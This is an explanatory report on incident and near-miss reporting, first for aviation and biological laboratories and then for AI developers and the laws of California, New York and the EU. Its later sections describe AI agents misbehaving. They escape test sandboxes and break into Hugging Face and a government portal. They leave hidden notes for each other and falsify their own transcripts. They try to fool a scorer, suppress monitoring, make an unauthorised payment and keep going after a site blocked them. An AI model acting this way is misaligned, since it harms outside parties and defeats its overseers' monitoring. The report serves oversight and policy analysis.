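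The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and airlines, first ran the new reporting system itself and received few reports. Within months it handed the work to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System was receiving about 50,000 reports a year by 2010.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers can send reports to NASA without going through their managers. They describe what happened in their own words, and NASA staff can contact them with questions. The staff then remove the names of the reporter, the airline and the airport, and anything else that could identify the people involved. They also destroy the identifying part of the original report, so no court can later demand it. NASA sends urgent warnings to the FAA and airlines, publishes a monthly bulletin and lets outside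 researchers use its database.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who send them, unless the reports involve an accident or a crime. If the agency learns of a violation in another way, it can still find that a pilot who reported it broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets several conditions. Under the rules that GAO described in 2010, she must have filed her report within 10 days and had no violations in the previous five years. Her act must not have been deliberate or involve a crime, an accident or evidence of incompetence.

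GAO cites research suggesting that pilots would not send reports without immunity. But immunity is not always necessary. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, launched an internal reporting system that gave staff confidentiality but no general immunity. Reports rose from 300 in 2000 to 75,000 in 2005. Some hospitals gave a plate of cookies for the best report of the month. More importantly, they let doctors and nurses help investigate reports, so staff could see that reporting led to changes in procedure rather than punishment.

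The veterans' hospitals also paid NASA to run an outside system modelled on the aviation one. The internal system received about 1,000 reports for every one that NASA received, and the department closed the NASA system in 2009 to save money. The ratio suggests that most hospital staff were willing to report internally once managers had earned their trust. The outside system could still have been useful, because the few people who used it may have had the most to fear from their own hospital.

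More reports don't prove that a workplace has become safer. NASA's staff had the resources to analyse only the most hazardous cases in depth. A 1994 review also found that many FAA employees thought the aviation reporting system was of limited use, and some suspected that pilots reported mainly to gain immunity. They may have been right, but a pilot who reports out of self-interest can still reveal a misleading map.

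### Why laboratories have no equivalent

Americans have been proposing a similar system for laboratories since at least 2009, when members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to create one, but neither became law. The next year GAO recommended that any national system be voluntary, confidential and open to everyone who works in a laboratory, including cleaners and security guards. It also suggested that the select agent program consider limited immunity for laboratories that report their own violations. The health department, which includes CDC, disagreed with two of GAO's three recommendations for the program and partly agreed with the third. The Department of Agriculture accepted all three.

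After the federal laboratory accidents of 2014, expert committees advising the White House revived the idea of a reporting system for select agents, modelled on the aviation one, in which nobody would be punished for reporting. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Haines and Gronvall, 2023) found that by 2022 the government had ignored six of the committees' 33 recommendations and only partly carried out another 11. It had not created the reporting system.

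Laboratory workers probably stay silent partly because nobody is in charge of all laboratories. The FAA regulates all civil aviation, so it can promise a pilot who reports a mistake that it won't suspend her licence. In 2010 GAO could not establish how many biological laboratories the United States had, and only those working with select agents had a single program overseeing them. A university, a research funder and a safety regulator might each punish the same mistake, and a promise from one would not bind the others. Congress could solve this with a law, but the people who would benefit are fewer and less visible than airline passengers.

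*Reporting all biosafety errors could improve labs worldwide* makes the more modest proposal of expanding ABSA International's database to cover all kinds of incident. This would not require a new organisation. But ABSA limited the database to published infections partly because it feared legal liability and false reports, and expanding it would bring both problems back.

The aviation rules would also need changes to suit laboratories. They exclude accidents, so an exact copy would protect a technician who pricked her finger and stayed well, but not one who fell ill. Since some infections take weeks to appear, a technician might not know by the 10-day reporting deadline whether she was protected. A laboratory system should therefore base protection on what she did and when she reported it, regardless of whether she turns out to be infected.

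A laboratory technician who reports an accident may need medical treatment, which an anonymous report to a distant agency can't provide. Her employer's doctor has to know her name, even if the report to the national system omits it. Immunity from punishment may also be worth less to her than to a pilot, who has a good reason to report a mistake first because an air traffic controller may notice it. A technician who works alone at night may be the only person who knows that anything went wrong. If silence already protects her, she needs another reason to report, such as treatment or the knowledge that her report will improve the laboratory.

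In April 2010, the inspector general of the government's health department, who investigates fraud and misconduct, opened his existing hotline to anonymous complaints about select agent safety. The hotline is more useful to a worker who sees her employer hiding an infection than to one who has made a mistake herself, because it offers no immunity and its purpose is to help investigators find wrongdoing. If a worker who made a mistake stays anonymous, investigators may have no way to ask her how the accident happened.

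In 2024 the hotline recorded one report about select agents, while laboratories officially reported 273 releases. Workers may have had little to complain about, or they may not have known about the hotline or trusted it. Either way, laboratories can't learn much about near misses from one report a year.

### Does protection weaken accountability?

Protecting people who report can seem unfair to the people their mistakes endanger. Manheim acknowledges that employers have a legitimate interest in knowing which workers are careless, and victims' families want somebody to answer for a death. After a fatal air accident in Australia, public demands for redress and pressure from the regulator led to a law change that weakened the confidentiality of the country's reporting system. By 2008 the number of reports had fallen. New Zealand's first aviation reporting system failed after a breach of confidentiality.

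Protection can cover honest mistakes without covering recklessness or concealment. Under such a rule, Texas A&M could have received a reduced penalty for any safety violation that caused the *Brucella* infection if it had reported the infection promptly. If it had still said nothing for a year, it would have faced the full penalty for its silence. Manheim also argues that punishing people who fail to report is consistent with protecting those who do. Together, the two policies give people a stronger reason to come forward than either does alone.

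It is harder to decide what counts as an honest mistake. The worker who handled HIV samples without goggles broke a rule, probably on purpose. The interviewee guessed that this colleague, who had done the job many times, no longer saw the need for them. The aviation rules would not protect someone who broke a rule deliberately. But workers like this one need to report quickly, and others in the laboratory may have skipped their goggles too. If managers punish one person for something that everyone does, the others will learn to hide it.

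A sensible rule would distinguish shortcuts that colleagues generally accept from acts they would recognise as dangerous. If a worker reports an accepted shortcut, such as the unbalanced centrifuge tubes, the laboratory should correct the practice without punishing her. Someone outside her chain of command should decide which kind of act it was, since her supervisor may have taught her the shortcut.

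Confidentiality can protect an institution as well as a worker. The Sunshine Project exposed Texas A&M only because it could obtain documents about the university. If a law had sealed every accident record to encourage reporting, the university might have escaped punishment. One compromise is to keep workers' names secret but publish the institution's name and an account of the accident. This would work well for a large university, but in a laboratory with four employees, colleagues and neighbours could probably guess who was involved.

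## What records of AI incidents exist without a legal duty to report?

Public records of AI incidents come from two main sources. Volunteers, researchers and one international organisation compile databases, mostly from news stories, much as Wikipedia's editors compile the list of laboratory incidents. In 2026 AI companies also began publishing regular accounts of how their own AI agents had misbehaved, whereas few laboratories publish regular accounts of their own incidents.

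### Databases built from the news

The closest match to the Wikipedia list is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020. According to Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, anyone can submit a news story about an AI failure, and staff and volunteer editors review the submissions and group stories about the same event under one incident. The Responsible AI Collaborative oversees the database, and UL Research Institutes, a safety science organisation, sponsors it. In September 2023 the database held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, or about five reports per incident. This average suggests that the database leans towards events the press found interesting, though a few famous cases could account for much of it.

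AIID's editors accept near misses, since they define an incident as an alleged harm or "near harm" to people, property or the environment. They have a separate category, "issues", for harms that have yet to occur. But somebody has to publish a story about an event before AIID can list it. Dixon and Frase describe three of the 13 incidents that volunteers submitted in May and June 2023. These were a chatbot that reportedly gave bad advice to people with eating disorders, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market, and a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, in which the number of reported crashes had passed 736. None of these was a near miss, and the Tesla entry combines many events into one, as Wikipedia's single row for the Dugway anthrax shipments does.

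The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) is an independent project that began in June 2019. By July 2023, its Google spreadsheet had more than 1,100 entries. Its editors also rely on media reports, which they assess for relevance, impact, credibility and volume. Because the repository includes controversies, an event that harmed nobody could qualify if enough people argued about it, though a near miss that nobody heard about could not. The editors also excluded artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, presumably because they considered them hypothetical.

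The two databases classify harm differently and collect different details about each event. Dixon and Frase conclude that these differences make the databases hard to compare, which is also true of the laboratory lists.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which started in 2023, uses software to search the web for news about AI and classify what it finds as incidents or hazards, without waiting for submissions. Near misses count as hazards under the OECD's definitions, but so do many other things. In August 2026 the monitor added an entry on OpenAI's decision to dissolve its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) says that losing the team "plausibly increases the chance" of future incidents. That may be true, but the event was a company reorganisation, and anyone looking for near misses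 would have to filter out entries like this one.

Automation also introduces errors. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) lists Modal, a cloud computing company, among the companies that OpenAI's agents breached. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent broke into an application that one of Modal's customers was running, and Modal confirmed that its own platform was unharmed. The summary also states that no agents left OpenAI's network, although they ran commands on another company's servers. The page carries a disclaimer that the information doesn't represent the OECD's official views. Wikipedia's row on Irkutsk has a similar error, but a volunteer can correct it.

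Wei and Heim have a more basic criticism of independent databases such as AIID and AIAAIC. They cite a 2025 paper by Richards, Benn and Zilka, which found that the databases lack support from the organisations involved and often lack the information others need to learn from an incident. Most of AIID's top contributors come from civil society rather than AI companies. An outsider can record that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but usually can't find out which change in its training caused the mistake.

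### A catalogue that doesn't depend on journalists

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has compiled a list that is much better at including near misses. The list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, covers 44 incidents in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in documents that AI companies had published, and companies shared the other two on condition of anonymity, so none came from a news story.

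METR scored each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent managed to disable its monitors or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if companies had applied it.

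The list can't be used to compare companies. Of the 24 incidents from published documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the long reports it publishes about its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had published more cases in enough detail for METR to use, so the difference doesn't mean that its models misbehaved seven times as often. Canadian hospitals may look worse than private companies for the same reason.

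The total of 44 isn't meaningful either. METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests but included only those it thought most interesting. It also warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't notice.

### OpenAI's disclosures

Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, whose review covers work up to 2023, knew of no major AI company with a policy for reporting incidents. They quote a 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues on the likely reason, which is that a company that discloses an incident gets bad publicity, while everyone who learns from it benefits. But in a 2023 survey of 51 experts they also cite, 96 percent agreed that AI companies should report accidents and near misses to governments and to each other.

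OpenAI adopted a policy on disclosing misalignment in September 2026, after outsiders exposed an incident that it had kept quiet. Its agents had been writing to DseWiki, a German site for software developers, since mid-May. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents and reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. They published their findings on 4 September.

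Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. The company said the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared" and argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such misbehaviour. CTech noted that OpenAI did not immediately say why it had waited. OpenAI could have told the wiki's owner without a standard, though the lack of one is a real problem. Similarity to earlier incidents is also a weak argument for not reporting this one, because repeated incidents are evidence that a fault is widespread.

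More cases soon came out in the same way. On 9 September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached other websites that the company had not named. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested one campus news page tens of thousands of times. In doing so, they wrote one user's access key into a log that anyone could read. Agents that use the internet leave traces on other people's computers, so outsiders can sometimes discover an incident without the company's help. Outsiders could not discover what agents did inside OpenAI's own systems in this way.

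On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports about behaviour from the previous six months. Misalignment here means that a model fails to follow instructions or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. OpenAI also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

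By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases. They dated from January to 6 October, but most happened in May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four most recently disclosed cases all happened in June, and OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September.

OpenAI probably found these incidents by going back over old records. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, it reviewed millions of past runs for misbehaviour. A company that keeps its agents' logs can keep finding past incidents, so a rising total may only mean that it is searching harder.

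The reports contain details that journalists could hardly have found on their own. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site had blocked it. The model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) includes repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but the model carried on. A second AI model, which graded the work, marked some of the resulting answers as correct. Other developers can check their own graders for the same fault, which matters because rewarding answers obtained by breaking in may train the next model to break in too.

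In another case, on 26 June, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found during a test. It reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

Future AI incident reports may be less informative about a model's reasoning, whereas a laboratory can ask a technician what she was thinking. In OpenAI's tests of its newer model, Astra, the chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour, according to Fortune's (2026) article on the wiki incident.

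OpenAI decides what goes on the page, and its framework covers only misalignment. If a chatbot followed its instructions but gave a patient dangerous advice, the case might not qualify. OpenAI also hasn't published how many runs the 19 cases came from, so nobody outside the company can tell how often such cases occur.

### Anthropic's four cases

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It describes them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected the tests to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

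These are real examples of the test in which the bank turns out to exist. Anthropic put only part of the blame on the wrong connection, because it judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. An ordinary news report could have covered the break-ins, but probably not what the models had reason to believe.

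First disclosures can also understate an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both later acknowledged that their incidents had gone further than they first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. This is understandable early in an investigation, but a database that copies the first announcement will keep the milder version if no editor updates it, as happened with Wikipedia's entry on the Beijing SARS infections.

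### How long did people wait to find out?

The delays in 2026 varied greatly. The table covers five cases, all involving OpenAI's agents. One is the breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates for that case come from Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | When those affected learned | When the public learned | Harm |
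|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | From mid-May | OpenAI, and separately outside researchers | Not known | 4 September | Thousands of unwanted posts on a nearly abandoned site |
| Medicare data portal | June | Not the government | September | By November | Unauthorised access, with direct effects that the prime minister called minor |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | OpenAI, in September | Not known | October | An unauthorised payment |
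| OpenAI's internal software store | 26 June to 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring tools | From 27 June, as OpenAI itself was affected | August | An outage, but no known harm outside OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | At the time, but not who was responsible until 20 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | Agents broke in and copied passwords, data and private code |

The hospital bed case may be the same event as the Medicare breach, since both happened in June and involved government health data. OpenAI did not name the website in its report, so readers can't be sure. A public database that drew on both accounts might count the breach twice.

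The public waited about 16 weeks to learn of the wallet and wiki incidents. In Canada, half of the laboratories' exposure reports for 2024 reached the regulator within five days. The fastest disclosure in the table was for the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim had already announced, and disclosure took much longer when only OpenAI knew of the incident.

Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable", though he considered its direct effects minor. The delay matters regardless of the harm, because until September the government didn't know about the breach and so couldn't check what the agent had accessed or close the gap that had let it in.

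### The warnings before Hugging Face

The best-documented AI incident so far is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows how many warnings came before it.

The agents worked in sealed test environments, where they were not supposed to communicate with each other or use the internet freely. In May some of them began leaving notes for each other in a shared store of software packages. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using these notes and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

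On 4 July the agents overloaded the store and it stopped working. The next day staff found that someone or something had taken control of it with administrator privileges. They shut it down, blocked the routes the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way out, and on 11 July they started breaking into Hugging Face.

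For everyone outside OpenAI, the events of May, June and early July were near misses. None could have appeared in AIID or any other public list, because nobody outside the company knew about them. OpenAI's staff knew, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the notes between agents meant. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. Like biosafety reports that never leave a university, these warnings did not reach anyone who could act on them. An internal record grouping the three episodes by cause might have helped, since each looked manageable on its own.

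OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the break-in. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then announced it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert showed that agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI realised that its own agents might be the intruders only on 20 July, when investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files.

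The first public statement, by OpenAI (2026) on 21 July, would lead a reader who had no other source to think that the company's monitoring had worked better than it did. It described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and added that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the August report, the alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems, and at first staff had no indication that it was related to Hugging Face. OpenAI did label the July findings as preliminary.

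### What the outside investigators added

On 26 August METR also published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's July statement had not given the number of agents involved. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), only one or two agents had previously been thought responsible.

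The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote in July that the agents wanted to get the solutions to their test from Hugging Face, and its August report still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

To pass the test, an agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, so they hardly needed to steal answers. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, a check that OpenAI had never switched on. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, which led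 to the attack on Hugging Face.

The difference affects what a developer should fix. Storing the answers more securely is the obvious remedy if agents break into other companies to steal them, but it would do little if agents break in because they face impossible tasks and are mistaken about how they will be graded. METR's explanation is probably closer to the truth, because the investigators examined the reasons that agents gave for joining the attack. But the two accounts overlap, since Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, that some agents were looking for solutions to specific tasks.

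The agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts, which matters for anyone who hopes to build a record of incidents from automatic logs. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small trials, and they saw no agent succeed in deleting its past actions from the main record, but they couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries.

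### The access they needed

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. Many of the transcripts were too long for a person to read, so AI models did much of the analysis. OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free computing credit for this, and METR took no payment.

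The original plan was a visit of only two days. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out what was missing, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. They substantially expanded and revised their report as a result. Outside investigators therefore need both a first look at the files and the right to return with more questions.

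OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the attack on its own systems on 19 July. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether it had investigated properly or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators couldn't query the model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. Much of their analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken a small part in the attack.

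OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. Any inspector who needs a laboratory's invitation to enter will have the same worry, however honest she is.

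Even before this investigation began, METR had asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing the work, according to The Decoder. For now, an outside investigation happens when a company agrees to one, and incidents less famous than the Hugging Face break-in are much less likely to be investigated this way.

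### Do AI companies tell each other?

The companies have at least one formal channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't easily tell how many incidents members share this way, or whether they include near misses. The two incidents that companies gave METR anonymously show that some will share a case if a third party hides their name. Two is a very small number, but METR's assessment covered only February and March 2026.

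On 6 July, a day after its staff found that the software store had been taken over, OpenAI told JFrog, the software's maker, about the flaw. Computer security has a long-established custom of warning a product's maker privately, so the staff knew whom to tell and roughly what to say. No such custom covered the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI did not publicly disclose that its agents had broken out of a test until 21 July, after they had attacked another company.

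An earlier warning might have helped other developers. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents had also set up improvised message boards. A short notice in late May, when an OpenAI team first saw the notes, might have prompted those companies to search their own logs. The notice would only have needed to describe what the agents were doing and where to look, without naming a culprit or explaining a cause.

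## What must AI developers report by law, and do near misses count?

Since 1 January 2026, the developers of the most powerful AI models have had to report certain incidents to the state of California. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, the office that receives the reports concluded that the law did not cover the break-in. New York, Illinois and the European Union have also passed reporting laws. All of these laws exclude almost every near miss, because most of their definitions require an injury, a death or serious damage.

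### Who must report, and to whom

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All of these developers must report incidents, but some of the law's other duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

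New York's equivalent is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

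The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. One applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The other applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU, high-risk systems |
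|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 in the original act |
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition as California's | A "serious incident" | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or less for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure |
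| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each country |

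The start date for high-risk systems is the least certain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The reporting duty is in a different part of the act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so delaying the rules that define them would in practice delay reporting too.

The act also sets no deadline in days for reporting incidents with general-purpose models, but the EU's Code of Practice does. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among those that have. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

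New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but the two periods may start at different moments. California's starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's starts when the developer determines that one has occurred, according to Hochul's signing memo, which is reprinted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that spends three weeks deciding whether an event qualifies could therefore still report on time in New York.

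### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. It can take four forms:

- Somebody accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
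- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

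The first three forms require harm, and the thresholds produce odd results. A developer must report an agent that escapes the developer's control and causes someone to break a finger, but probably doesn't have to report one that escapes and does $900 million of damage without injuring anyone. If spies stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to tell California until the theft led to an injury.

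Canada requires laboratories to report much earlier, after an exposure, whether or not anyone falls ill. If the requirement had applied only to infections, it would have covered at most three of the 71 exposure incidents that laboratories reported for 2024.

New York's legislature passed a broader version of the law in June 2025, which also covered a model acting without a user's request, the theft of a model, and critical failures of a developer's controls. Developers would have had to report these events even if nobody was injured, provided they were demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act replaced this wording with California's, which made it easier to comply with both laws but excluded most near misses.

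Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, also wrote an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

### How far does the deception clause reach?

Only the fourth form does not require harm, so a near miss must fit that form to be reportable in the three states.

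The provision on deception applies only if a model's behavior meets several conditions. The deception must be aimed at the developer, so lying to a customer or tricking another company's server is not enough. It must also concern the developer's controls or monitoring, which excludes a model that invents a source to please its developer.

The law's exception for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, and a model that deceives its developer during a hacking test could still meet the law's condition on deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly, saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

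The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to apply. The law doesn't specify how large an increase is material or what baseline the developer should use. A developer may need a long investigation to find out whether the risk increased materially. As Arnold and Llerena point out, incident reporting is meant to produce that kind of information, but the clause requires the developer to have it before the duty to report applies.

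The law covers a model that uses deception "to subvert" controls, which could mean either that the model succeeded or only that it tried. If trying is enough, a developer might have to report an attempt that its monitors caught. No court seems to have decided which reading is right.

### A break-in that injures nobody

If an agent enters another company's computers, copies some files and hurts no one, this is not a critical safety incident under the first three forms in California's law, unless the damage is enormous. The fourth form depends on how the agent behaved towards its own developer, so if two agents did identical damage to the same victim, the developer might have to report only the one that had also lied to its monitors.

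Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. His statement is the best evidence of how California applies the law, but it doesn't bind a court.

Arnold and Llerena were less certain in July. They thought the agents might have used deception and that the exception for evaluations probably did not apply. But they thought catastrophic risk would be hard to show after an incident that injured no one and did limited financial harm. They also noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

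That changed on 26 August, 16 days after the hearing, when the outside investigators reported that some agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts. This makes the case for deception much stronger. However, the agents were mostly trying to fool a transcript check that OpenAI had never switched on. It is unclear whether a model can "subvert" monitoring that was never on, although a law concerned with dangerous models should arguably treat the attempt the same way as successful subversion.

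It is still unclear whether the break-in meets the catastrophic risk condition. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the kinds of conduct the law lists, and hundreds of agents took part in this one. But the deception must have demonstrated a greater risk of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it did. The state's answer is therefore defensible based on the law's text alone.

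Even if the law had required OpenAI to report the break-in, the state would have learned little from the report. A report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. OpenAI's deadline would have been 4 August, 15 days after it realised that its agents were responsible. By then it had publicly announced its role, and the technical report it published later that month was far more detailed than the law requires.

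The EU's definition is broader than California's, but it also generally requires harm. A serious incident is an AI system failure that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems report these incidents to national authorities.

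A break-in that injures nobody could qualify through the clause on fundamental rights. If the agent copied people's medical records, for example, it might have caused a breach of data protection law. The case would be much weaker if it copied only test answers.

The Code of Practice gives its signatories a clearer reason to report. They have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. The wording could mean attacks on the model, attacks by the model or both. The five days start when the developer learns that its model was involved, which fits either reading. A cautious signatory would report the break-in, at least if the agent ran on a model that the signatory had released in the EU. The duty to report is less clear for a model that has never left the developer's own computers.

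### A login that a safeguard blocks

The other test case is the agent that finds a password and tries it on the payroll system, which refuses the login. California law would not require the developer to report this, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer. That would be true even if the password had expired only the day before, because the law has no test of how close an event came to causing harm.

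Now suppose the agent also tries to delete the login attempt from its log, and the developer's monitoring tool stops it. The agent has used deception against monitoring, and the attempt could count under the broader reading of "to subvert". But an agent trying to look at salaries poses little threat to 50 lives, so the developer could still reasonably decide not to report it.

Some real events come closer to fitting the clause. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents acted against the developer's controls during ordinary work. Whether OpenAI had to report these actions depends on whether the agents used deception and how much danger the actions revealed.

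The blocked login would not be reportable in the EU either, because it led to none of the listed harms. A provider of a high-risk system has to report an "incident or malfunction" only if it leads to serious harm. According to the law firm Hunton, the Commission's draft guidance for these systems gives misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of an "incident or malfunction". The European Commission (2025) also states in the draft that it doesn't cover general-purpose models, so a frontier developer can't rely on its examples.

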